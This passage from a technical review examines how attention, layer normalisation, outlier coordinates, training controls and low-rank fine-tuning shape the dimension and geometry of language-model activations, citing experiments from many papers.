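Rank collapse and clustering make the tokens within one prompt alike, but they do not necessarily make different prompts alike. If a second prompt's tokens start at (1, 0) and (0, −1), adding the mean at each layer also raises their cosine to 0.97 after three layers. However, they converge on the direction (1, −1), at right angles to the first prompt's (1, 1), so the two prompts stay as different as their means. An estimate of dimension that uses the last token of each of 10,000 prompts therefore need not fall when tokens within a prompt cluster.

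An effect can reduce the dimension of representations across prompts only if it is the same in every prompt. A shared offset meets this condition, but it only moves the centre of the activations. A first token with massive activations has nearly the same representation in every prompt, so it distorts only samples that include first tokens.

The output matrix of an attention block is also the same for every prompt, and it limits the directions available. In *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (2025), Junxuan Wang and colleagues found that about 60% of the directions accounted for 99% of the variance in attention outputs across several families of models, and they traced this to the output matrix. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 60% is about 2,460 directions, far too many to explain an intrinsic dimension near 20.

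## What does layer normalisation do to the shape of activations?

Layer normalisation acts on each token's vector separately and fixes its length, unlike attention, which mixes the vectors of different tokens. Fixing the length removes only one degree of freedom out of thousands, so it hardly limits where activations can lie. But layer normalisation affects how fast the tokens' vectors cluster, and in one small Qwen model it changes the measured effective rank almost 300-fold.

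### From a hyperplane to an ellipsoid

In symbols, the two common forms for a vector x with d coordinates are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄) / σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x)

Here x̄, σ and rms(x) are the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of the coordinates, γ holds the learned gains, β is the learned offset, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Without gains and offset, LayerNorm turns the vector (3, 1, −1, 1) into about (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). It subtracts the mean, 1, to get (2, 0, −2, 0), then divides by the standard deviation, √2. The result has length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. With d coordinates, every output has length √d, because its squared coordinates average 1. RMSNorm turns the same vector into about (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58), which also has length 2.

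Subtracting the mean projects the activation vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) explains. Dividing by the standard deviation then places it on a sphere within that hyperplane. The learned gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the learned offset shifts it. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so its sphere has one more dimension.

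Doubling the example and adding 1 to each coordinate gives (7, 3, −1, 3), which LayerNorm maps to the same output, (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that LayerNorm maps each plane containing the all-ones direction to two opposite points. LayerNorm therefore discards two numbers per vector, the mean and the length, while RMSNorm discards only the length.

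LayerNorm removes the mean and scale of each activation vector, and RMSNorm removes only the scale, so activations with 4,096 coordinates keep 4,094 or 4,095 dimensions. A set of activations with intrinsic dimension 1,000 would still have at least 998 after LayerNorm, so normalisation alone cannot produce an intrinsic dimension near 20. In models that normalise only the input to each block, the residual stream keeps the mean and scale.

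### Rank and spread

Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025), in *The Geometry of BERT*, argue that LayerNorm doesn't affect the rank of a set of token vectors. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix, dividing each row by its standard deviation leaves the rank unchanged, and subtracting each row's mean amounts to subtracting a rank-1 matrix, which can change the rank by at most one. Cirrincione later gave conditions under which the rank stays exactly the same, including that no gain is zero and that the all-ones vector is not a weighted sum of the token vectors.

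Cirrincione also states that normalisation preserves the affine rank, the dimension of the smallest flat surface that contains all the points. This is not always true. The points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a straight line, but scaling each to length 1 puts them on an arc, which raises the affine rank from 1 to 2.

Exact rank also ignores how evenly the variance is spread. In the earlier example of a prompt with 100 perpendicular token vectors, one has length 1,000 and the rest have length 10, which gives an effective rank of about 1.1. Scaling them all to the same length raises the effective rank to 99 without changing the exact rank.

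This distinction helps reconcile the rank proofs with *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024), which found that normalisation can prevent rank collapse. The paper studied networks that alternate attention with rescaling to unit length, without skip connections or MLPs. If the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, the tokens still converge exponentially, but other value matrices can keep them apart.

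The counterexample needs only two tokens with two coordinates each. The value matrix maps (a, b) to (a, 2a + b). The first token is (0, 1), which the matrix leaves unchanged. The second is (−0.5, −0.87) and attends equally to both tokens.

1. Attention averages the two vectors, giving (−0.25, 0.07).
2. The value matrix turns this into (−0.25, −0.43), which points the same way as the second token did at the start but is half as long.
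3. Normalisation restores the length, so the second token is back where it started.

Without the rescaling in the third step, the shortened vector has less weight in the next average, and the second token eventually converges to (0, 1). The rescaling itself leaves the rank at 2, but it prevents this collapse by changing how much each token counts in the next layer's average.

Wu and colleagues proved that suitable weights allow stable arrangements of any rank, but their simulations suggest that relatively few inputs reach them. They also measured trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. The token vectors kept full rank at every layer, while their cosine similarities rose with depth.

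### Before or after the addition

The original transformer and BERT normalise the residual stream after adding each block's output, an arrangement called Post-LN. GPT and Llama models use Pre-LN, which normalises only the input to each block. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by extending Geshkovski and colleagues' model of tokens moving on a sphere.

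Each token's vector has a direction and a length r. Attention pushes the vector sideways, which turns it at a rate equal to the size of the push divided by r. Post-LN resets r to 1 at every layer, while Pre-LN lets it grow. With Pre-LN, once the tokens in a cluster point nearly the same way, each layer adds about one unit in their shared direction, so r is roughly t after t layers. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by 5.7°, but a vector of length 10 by only 0.57°.

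Let ε be 1 minus the cosine similarity of two tokens. When the tokens are already close,

Post-LN: rate of change of ε = −2ε, so ε shrinks like e^(−2t)

Pre-LN: rate of change of ε = −2ε/t, so ε shrinks like 1/t²

Between layers 10 and 20, Post-LN would reduce ε by a factor of almost 500 million, and Pre-LN by a factor of 4.

These rates come from a model with no MLPs and with query, key and value matrices equal to the identity. In real transformers with random weights, lengths grow roughly as √t instead. With that growth, the same equation gives an ε that shrinks like e^(−4√t), which is a factor of about 190 between layers 10 and 20. In simulations with random weights, Post-LN also eventually collapsed the tokens faster than Pre-LN.

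The drawback of growing lengths is that late layers can barely change the vectors' direction. Karagodin and colleagues favour Peri-LN, which normalises each block's output as well as its input. This makes the early layers turn tokens further but keeps the clustering slow in later layers.

Keeping activation vectors at a fixed length does not necessarily make a language model worse. In *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced the residual addition with a rotation that preserves the vector's length. Their models with 24 and 36 layers reached a lower validation loss than Pre-LN models. The simplified theory predicts faster clustering at constant length, so either MLPs and trained weights counteract the clustering, or the clustering does little harm at these depths.

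### Outlier coordinates as a volume control

In many models, a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest for nearly every token, while massive activations occur in only a few tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models use both kinds of outlier to rescale other values through normalisation.

RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector, so one large coordinate shrinks all the others. It leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 10) into about (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 1.97). A small gain can then remove the outlier. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 304 was consistently large and that its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed near 1. With that gain, the 1.97 in the example becomes 0.008, so the next block receives the other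 three coordinates at about a fifth of their original size and almost nothing from the outlier.

They tested this by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. When they replaced normalisation with a function that treats each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but training then worked only with much smaller steps, and the final loss rose from 1.96 to 2.22. In another pair of models, a learned gate after each normalisation layer gave the model a direct way to rescale. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved slightly. The second comparison is better evidence that the outliers serve to rescale, because the gate made them much smaller without harming the model.

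An outlier coordinate distorts measurements differently depending on whether it varies between tokens. If its value is nearly the same for every token, it acts as a shared offset and raises only the average cosine similarity. If it varies, it can dominate the variance and lower the effective rank, even though a tiny normalisation gain leaves little of it in the next block's input.

Gains can also make variance uneven across coordinates. Two coordinates with equal variance have an effective rank of 2, but gains of 1 and 10 reduce it to about 1.06. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that gains generally increase with depth and often reach about 100 in models with softmax attention, compared with about 2 in models with linear attention, which omits the softmax. A measured dimension therefore depends on whether researchers record the vectors before or after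 the gains are applied.

### Why the last layer looks different

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured how much normalisation affects effective rank in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024 coordinates and 28 layers. The sample contained about 31,000 token vectors from 256 text sequences. Wang calculated effective rank in two ways, from the covariance eigenvalues and from the singular values of the uncentred data (as in the original RankMe), each with and without scaling every token vector to the same length.

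| Layer | Vectors scaled to equal length? | Variance along top direction | Effective rank, eigenvalues | Effective rank, singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
| 14 | Yes | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
| Last | No | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
| Last | Yes | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

In layer 14, massive activations push the eigenvalue version almost to its minimum of 1. The singular-value version stays well above 1, but scaling still raises it sixfold.

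Scaling hardly changes the last layer because Wang recorded those vectors after the model's final RMSNorm, which had already evened out their lengths. In the unscaled rows, the effective rank appears to rise from about 1 in the middle of the network to 193 at the end. With the same scaling applied in both places, it falls from 309 to 192.

The same mistake is easy to make with standard software. The output that the Hugging Face library calls the last hidden state includes the final normalisation, as Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*. Comparing it with raw vectors from earlier layers mixes the effects of depth and normalisation.

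### One length for many features

Because normalisation divides the whole vector by a single number, it can make unrelated features interfere. Suppose one part of a vector encodes a token's position and has length 3, while a perpendicular part encodes the token's type. If the type part has length 4, the whole vector has length 5, and scaling it to length 1 shrinks the position part to 0.6. If the type part has length 1, the position part shrinks only to 0.95. An attention head that uses only the position part would then score the same position differently depending on the length of the type part.

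In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) proved that Pre-LN avoids this interference only if each feature's part of the vector has a constant length and all the parts are perpendicular. Each feature must then lie on its own sphere, so it loses one dimension. When they artificially changed vector lengths by up to 10% in models trained to add numbers, attention switched to a different token about 1% of the time.

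Normalisation could favour circles over straight lines, because a point can move around a circle centred on the origin without changing the vector's length. Menary and colleagues found that vector lengths varied less in Pre-LN models than in models that normalise queries, keys and values instead, which fits this idea. Normalisation cannot be the only reason for circles, because word embeddings arrange the months in a circle without it.

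### Why high counts crowd together

Shaffy and colleagues show how normalisation can bend a straight line of activations into a curve. They analysed a single attention layer, with no skip connection or MLP, that counts the spaces in a text. In their construction, a marker at the end of the text contributes a vector A, and each space contributes another vector C, perpendicular to A. After n spaces, the attention output points in the direction of A + nC. These points are evenly spaced on a straight line, but normalising after attention places them on an arc at the angle

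θ_n = arctan(ωn)

where ω is the length of C divided by the length of A. With ω = 0.1, going from 0 to 1 spaces turns the vector by 5.7°, from 10 to 11 by 2.7°, and from 99 to 100 by only 0.06°. However long the text, all the counts fit within 90°. The intrinsic dimension remains 1, but the linear dimension rises from 1 to 2.

Softmax attention also crowds high counts together, because it divides by the total attention weight. In this construction, normalising after attention cancels that division and divides by the vector's length instead, which grows more slowly. If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the marker, they increase the softmax divisor by 10% but the length by only 0.5%. To recover counts up to L by rounding a weighted sum of coordinates, the weights must grow in proportion to L without normalisation, but only in proportion to L^(3/4) with normalisation and learned gains.

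Qwen3-4B's activations for high counts are also closer together than those for low counts. Shaffy and colleagues asked the model to count how often one letter appeared in 256-letter sequences, and averaged the activations for each count. After the last block but before the final normalisation, the averages for neighbouring counts were 0.45 times as far apart between 91 and 100 as between 1 and 10. A linear probe, which worked best on the output of the first block, recovered 77% of the counts from 1 to 10 exactly, but 62% of those from 91 to 100.

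The ten averages for low counts had an effective rank of 1.3, close to a straight line, while those for high counts had an effective rank of 6.8. A single arc lies in a plane, so its effective rank cannot exceed 2, and the high counts therefore follow a more complicated path. Noise may also contribute to the higher rank, since random differences between prompts make up more of the variance when the averages are close together.

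The Qwen result does not show that normalisation causes the crowding. Every sequence had the same total number of letters, and under that condition the simplified softmax layer without normalisation can space the counts evenly. Testing the cause would require training the same model with and without normalisation and comparing the gaps between counts.

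## What is left when the weights are untrained or the text is scrambled?

An untrained transformer has the same attention, normalisation and skip connections as a trained one, but its random weights contain nothing learned from text. If its activations are already low-dimensional, training is not the cause. Scrambling the text removes word order but keeps the trained weights. Researchers can also train a different architecture on the same data and check for the same structure.

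None of these controls isolates a single factor. An untrained network still starts every use of "Monday" from the same embedding, so its activations reflect which tokens occur and how often. A trained model has rarely seen scrambled text, so its activations may change because the input is unfamiliar as well as because the grammar is gone.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves mixed together |
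|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | Everything learned from text | Architecture, the scale of the random weights, token frequencies |
| Scrambled input, trained weights | Word order and meaning | Missing meaning and unfamiliar input |
| Training on altered text | One pattern, from the start | That pattern and how predictable the text is |
| New architecture, same data | Attention, or whatever part differs | Shared data, tokeniser and objective |

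Altering the text before training is the clearest way to test whether the structure comes from the data. Deleting month co-occurrences from word-embedding statistics was one such control, but repeating it with a transformer takes far more compute.

### A peak that needs real text

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) gave 20-word passages to five models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used the Gride estimator on samples of 10,000 passages to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last token's activations at every layer. In Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, the estimate began rising at about layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly fallen back by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23.

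They then shuffled all the tokens in each corpus before cutting it into passages, which preserves word frequencies but mixes words from unrelated documents. On the shuffled text, the estimate stayed low in every layer. Real and shuffled passages can both end on any word, so the two samples should contain a similar mix of last words. This makes it unlikely that the result comes from an imbalance in distinct words, which had reversed the comparison between nouns and prepositions.

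The neighbour scale is less well matched. For Llama 3 on text from books, Cheng and colleagues used a scale of 32 for real passages and 128 for shuffled ones. Halving or doubling the scale hardly changed their estimates for real text, but these two scales differ by a factor of four.

The peak also grew during Pythia's training. Cheng and colleagues describe it as absent from untrained models, but the earliest checkpoint they list is step 512, when Pythia had processed about a billion tokens. That step falls within warm-up, when the effective rank collapses, so a low estimate there may be weak evidence about the architecture before training.

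Given the doubts about nearest-neighbour estimators, the peak may not mean that activations gain degrees of freedom. Schulte and Rügamer found that Gride estimates rise and fall with the evenness of the covariance spectrum. If the peak reflects that evenness, it would still be a product of learning, because trained middle layers spread the variance between passages over more directions, and do so much less when the passages are nonsense.

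Experiments by Lee and colleagues give a reason not to treat the two descriptions as equivalent. They generated sentences with 12 variable words and tied neighbouring words in groups, which reduced the independent choices from 12 to 6, 4 or 3. They also made a shuffled copy of each set. Linear dimension followed the number of possible word combinations throughout training, whether or not the sentences made sense. Intrinsic dimension did the same at first, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the architecture, but by the end of training it followed meaningful combinations. Computing the effective rank of Cheng and colleagues' real and shuffled activations would show which description fits the peak.

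Shuffling has the opposite effect on the tokens within one prompt. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of all 1,024 tokens in each of 2,244 prompts. Shuffling a prompt raised its peak dimension, and shuffling it in smaller blocks raised the peak further. They explain that tokens in a coherent prompt share a subject and so vary in fewer ways, whereas last tokens from different prompts have little in common. This explains the higher dimension across real prompts, but not why it falls when the prompts are shuffled. It may fall because a model can extract little from a nonsensical context, so the last token's activation depends mostly on the token itself.

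### Turning Wikipedia into time series

If pretraining builds structure that is not specific to language, it might be useful for other sequences, such as temperatures or sales figures. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, tested this with Qwen3-0.6B. They ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens through the frozen model and joined each token's activations from all 28 layers into one vector h_t of 28,672 numbers. A single linear map turned each vector into one value:

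y_t = w · h_t + b

Each passage became a series of 512 values, which they scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. No passage had a correct series to match. At each training step, the method compared every output with 128 series drawn from a bank of 10,000 real ones, and adjusted w and b to bring each output closer to its nearest match. A penalty discouraged the outputs from having similar frequency patterns.

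After training, the 1,920 outputs had 686 different nearest neighbours in the bank, which is 36% of the number of outputs. The average squared error was 0.72 on 1,000 new passages, compared with 0.67 on the training passages. For two series with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation, so an error of 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67.

Roger and colleagues repeated the test with random weights, random tokens, and both. A condition that produces only a few shapes could match those few well, so they also compared average error over equal numbers of distinct matches.

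| Weights | Input | Distinct matches reported | Error, best 4 | Error, best 54 | Error, best 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Wikipedia | 686 (36%) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Random | Wikipedia | 54 (2.8%) | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Trained | Random tokens | 4 (0.2%) | 0.33 | – | – |
| Random | Random tokens | – | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The figure of 54 matches for random weights and the last column can't both be right, because the last column averages over the best 200 distinct matches, which requires at least 200 matches (10%). The errors are better evidence than the match count. Over the best 200 matches, the average correlation was about 0.78 with trained weights and 0.51 with random weights. With random weights, real text did barely better than random tokens, so the architecture alone contributed little.

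The random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, so this control removed normal word frequencies along with word order. Shuffling the Wikipedia text would have removed the order but kept the frequencies. The result may also have a simpler explanation than a reusable manifold. Neighbouring sentences usually share a subject, so any summary of recent words changes gradually, as many real time series do. Testing a running average of word embeddings over the same passages would show how much of the match depends on using a language model.

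The text-derived series were also somewhat useful for forecasting. For each of 500 real series, Roger and colleagues searched 10,000 text-derived series for the one that best matched the first 256 values, then used its second half as the forecast. This forecast had an average squared error of 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last observed value. It was better in only 37% of cases, but often by a wide margin. But repeating the last value is a weak baseline. If the researchers scaled each whole series to variance 1, as in the matching experiment, a flat line at the mean would have an error of about 1.

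### Fine-tuning from pretrained and random weights

Roger and colleagues next trained the same network to forecast directly, starting from either pretrained or random weights. They divided the range of values into 1,024 bins and gave each bin a token, so forecasting became next-token prediction. The table shows the forecast error after 128 training steps, scored by comparing the predicted distribution with the true value (lower is better).

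| Weights that training could change | 1 step ahead, pretrained | 1 step ahead, random | 64 steps ahead, pretrained | 64 steps ahead, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.5 | 151.8 | 119.0 | 168.9 |
| Input and output layers | 59.6 | 111.6 | 141.5 | 141.3 |
| LoRA on attention | 20.1 | 154.5 | 137.2 | 171.4 |
| LoRA on attention, plus input and output layers | 22.5 | 50.7 | 138.8 | 137.9 |

Early in training, pretraining gave a large advantage in forecasting one step ahead, but at 64 steps ahead the advantage disappeared in two of the four set-ups. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, scored 11.9 and 116.6, better than every model in the table. By training step 4,096, the randomly initialized models had caught up in all four set-ups, and both groups were competitive with established forecasters. Pretraining therefore sped up learning but did not improve the final result.

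Roger and colleagues take the success of LoRA as evidence that fine-tuning only needs to select directions that pretraining has already built. Full training from random weights took 5.2 times as many steps to match LoRA applied to attention in a pretrained model. But low-rank updates also worked from random weights when given more time, so they can eventually succeed without a pretrained manifold. LoRA also makes low-rank changes by design, so this experiment does not show that full fine-tuning makes low-rank changes.

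The pretrained model may have learned faster because its gradients from different series pointed in similar directions. The researchers computed the gradient of the loss on each of 32 held-out series and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients. With pretrained weights, the average was high from the first step. With random weights, it stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when the loss also began to fall.

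High agreement does not have to come from knowledge of trends or cycles. Because a weight matrix's gradient at one position is the error signal δ times the input activation x, the cosine similarity of two such gradients is the product of two others:

cos(δxᵀ, δ′x′ᵀ) = cos(δ, δ′) · cos(x, x′)

Pretrained activations often share a large offset. If this offset gives two activations a cosine of 0.9 and their error signals have a cosine of 0.8, their gradients have a cosine of 0.72, the product of the two. If the activations are nearly perpendicular, the gradients are too, however similar the error signals are. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the effect of geometry from that of the initial weights' statistics.

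The researchers averaged the effective rank over the 28 layers and left out the first token of every series to avoid distortion from attention sinks. On time series, the effective rank fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps when the weights started out random. When training started from pretrained weights, the average fell from about 50 to 27, with a rise in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 17) and a fall in the early and late ones. On ordinary text, the fine-tuned model's effective rank fell from about 165 to 25 as it lost its ability to predict language.

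The starting value of 440, out of 1,024 coordinates, is the clearest result here about architecture. Before training, this transformer spread its activations over many directions, and training on time series concentrated them in fewer. The same happened in the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five parallel processes.

The starting weights also affected the shape of the representation. Given a sine wave, the model trained from random weights represented it as a simple arc, with 72% to 73% of the variance in two directions at the three layers shown. The model that started from pretrained weights formed more complicated loops, with 25% to 41% of the variance in two directions. Both models kept track of the position in the cycle, so the task did not determine the linear dimension of the representation. All these results come from one small model, one collection of series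 and one way of dividing values into bins.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Controls with random weights also matter for individual features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with models at initialisation and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The replacement controls for the scale of the weights, which usually changes during training.

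A language model wrote a description of the text that activates each feature. The feature was then scored on how well a model could use that description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature. In Pythia 6.9B, features from random and trained networks scored about equally well. Their scores differed more in smaller models.

In another control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, and the features' interpretability scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the features of random networks are interpretable because each token always has the same embedding. Those features mostly respond to one or a few tokens, so they are easy to describe accurately.

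In the later layers of the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they stayed tied to single tokens in every layer. Features that group different words by meaning are therefore stronger evidence of learning than readability alone, which is weak evidence.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for such groups without training an autoencoder. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they searched for coordinates that tend to have the same sign across 50 related tokens. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation from the rest of the vocabulary, the best coordinate scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, while the 95th percentile for random sets of 50 tokens was about 0.65. The comparison with random sets partly replaces a test on an untrained network, because with random embeddings the names of 50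 animals have no more in common than any other 50 tokens and should score like a random set.

### Similar geometry in different models

If several models develop the same geometry independently, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. To compare their five models, Cheng and colleagues took each passage's nearest neighbour in one model and found its rank among the passage's neighbours in another. They scaled the average rank so that 0 means the neighbours agree and 1 means they are unrelated. Scores were below 0.1 whenever they compared the peak layers of two models. This is only loose agreement, because with 10,000 passages a score of 0.1 means the nearest neighbour in one model is on average the 500th nearest in the other.

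*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) brings together fourteen methods that use the geometry shared by separately trained networks. One method describes each input by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of examples that both networks have processed. Rotating or rescaling a network's activations does not change these similarities, so components of separately trained networks can work together. Maiorca attributes the shared geometry to the data and the task, but the networks usually share both, so we cannot tell from the agreement which one matters.

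Some of the apparent agreement between models is also a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines the proposal that capable models converge on one representation of the world. It finds that the models' width and depth affect similarity scores, and corrects for this by comparing each score with those for randomly re-paired inputs. After the correction, the models' representations still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs generally.

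Comparing dimensions across models is harder still, because two networks can compute the same function with different internal coordinates. For example, moving a normalisation gain into the next matrix leaves the output unchanged but alters the variance of the vectors in between. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) therefore treats a count of components as a property of the model only if it is stable under such changes.

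### Separating data, architecture and tokeniser

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed these factors one at a time. They studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which are both stored weights and the activations that enter the first layer. In every language model and set of word embeddings they examined, they found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The raw frequencies of numbers in text contained the same waves, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

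These waves do not guarantee that a linear probe can recover a number's last digit. Suppose a number's embedding is a single value, its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits, so 347 becomes 7 + 34B. The average embeddings for consecutive last digits are always 1 apart, which produces the waves. If B is 0.001, all numbers ending in 7 have embeddings close to 7, but if B is 1, 347 and 401 both have the embedding 41, so the probe can't separate them.

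Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on 10 billion tokens of altered web text. The waves remained after every change, but the probe was no longer accurate after some of them. The scores below range from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect recovery of the last digit).

| Training text | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77 |
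| One number per sequence | 45 |
| Sequences of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, with the same frequencies | About 0 |

Frequencies alone therefore produce the waves. Arranging numbers by last digit also requires information about the words and other numbers around them.

Architecture also mattered. With the same data and AdamW, the transformer scored 72. Two recurrent networks without softmax attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 70 and 80, so this geometry does not require softmax attention. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed near 0 although its waves were stronger. Adding skip connections let the LSTM learn the arrangement, so some networks need them to form this geometry.

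The tokeniser can also produce shared geometry. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. The tokeniser splits a nine-digit number into three tokens of three digits each, so the model has to predict sums that wrap around at 1,000. These models arranged numbers by last digit with either of the two optimisers tested. When every number and sum fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around, and the geometry varied with the optimiser and the random seed. Two models may therefore arrange numbers in the same way only because their tokenisers split digits in the same way.

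## Why can fine-tuning succeed with so few adjustable directions?

Fine-tuning can work even when training adjusts only a few hundred numbers in a model with hundreds of millions of weights. Good solutions must therefore be easy to reach from the pretrained weights. But when training can change every weight, it may still take a high-dimensional path to them.

### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the test behind the fine-tuning dimension. They wrote a network's D weights as one long vector θ and restricted training to

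θ = θ₀ + P z

where θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns that never changes, and z is a vector of d trainable numbers that start at zero. Changing one number in z moves all D weights at once, in fixed random proportions. The researchers raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

They explain the result with a toy problem. The first 100 of 1,000 weights must sum to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the weights can move without breaking any of them, so the solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. A random subspace through the starting point almost surely meets this set if d is at least 10, and misses it if d is smaller. In the same way, a random line in ordinary space hits a plane but almost always misses another line. For a flat set of solutions,

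smallest d that works = number of weights − dimension of the set of solutions

The test therefore counts the conditions that a solution has to meet. The route that ordinary training takes doesn't enter into it.

A network for recognising handwritten digits could be trained by adjusting about 750 values instead of all 199,210 of its weights. Among 20 such networks, the total number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the number of adjustable values needed varied by a factor of only 1.33. Almost every extra weight only made the set of solutions larger.

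### Less to adjust after more pretraining

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the test to pretrained encoders in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. In the version shown here, some of the trainable numbers set how strongly each layer changes. The two tasks are deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC, about 3,700 examples) and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP, about 363,000 examples).

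| Model | Numbers needed, MRPC | Numbers needed, QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

These figures are upper bounds, because a better choice of subspace might need fewer numbers. The 90% threshold is lenient on yes-or-no questions. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, the threshold is 81%, which is only about three-quarters of the way from the 50% expected from guessing to the full fine-tuning result.

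Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and repeated the test on six datasets every 10,000 updates. The number of adjustable directions needed fell throughout pretraining and was consistently lower for easier datasets. It also tended to be lower in larger models, although those models differed in pretraining as well as size.

### Low-rank adaptation

A random subspace of the whole weight vector is awkward to train in, so most people who want a small update use LoRA. For each chosen weight matrix W₀, it learns two thin matrices, B and A:

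W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

Here r is the rank and α is a constant that scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the first step can use only the part of the gradient that lies in r random directions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as a gradient compressor for this reason. As training continues, A also changes, which shifts the adapter towards more useful directions.

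LoRA learns its directions during training, while the random-subspace test fixes them in advance. The updates that rank-8 LoRA can produce also don't form a subspace, because the sum of two rank-8 matrices can have rank 16. Researchers use both LoRA parameter counts and counts from the random-subspace test as measures of fine-tuning dimension, but the two aren't directly comparable.

He and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on LoRA and 20 of its variants. With a well-chosen learning rate, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

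### Thirteen numbers for mathematics

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 2.5 million numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, go much lower with a method called TinyLoRA:

W = W₀ + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

U and V hold the top two singular directions of the pretrained matrix, Σ holds the corresponding singular values, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share.

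The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

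Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in how much information the model has to absorb. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per sampled answer. A worked solution specifies every token, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of it.

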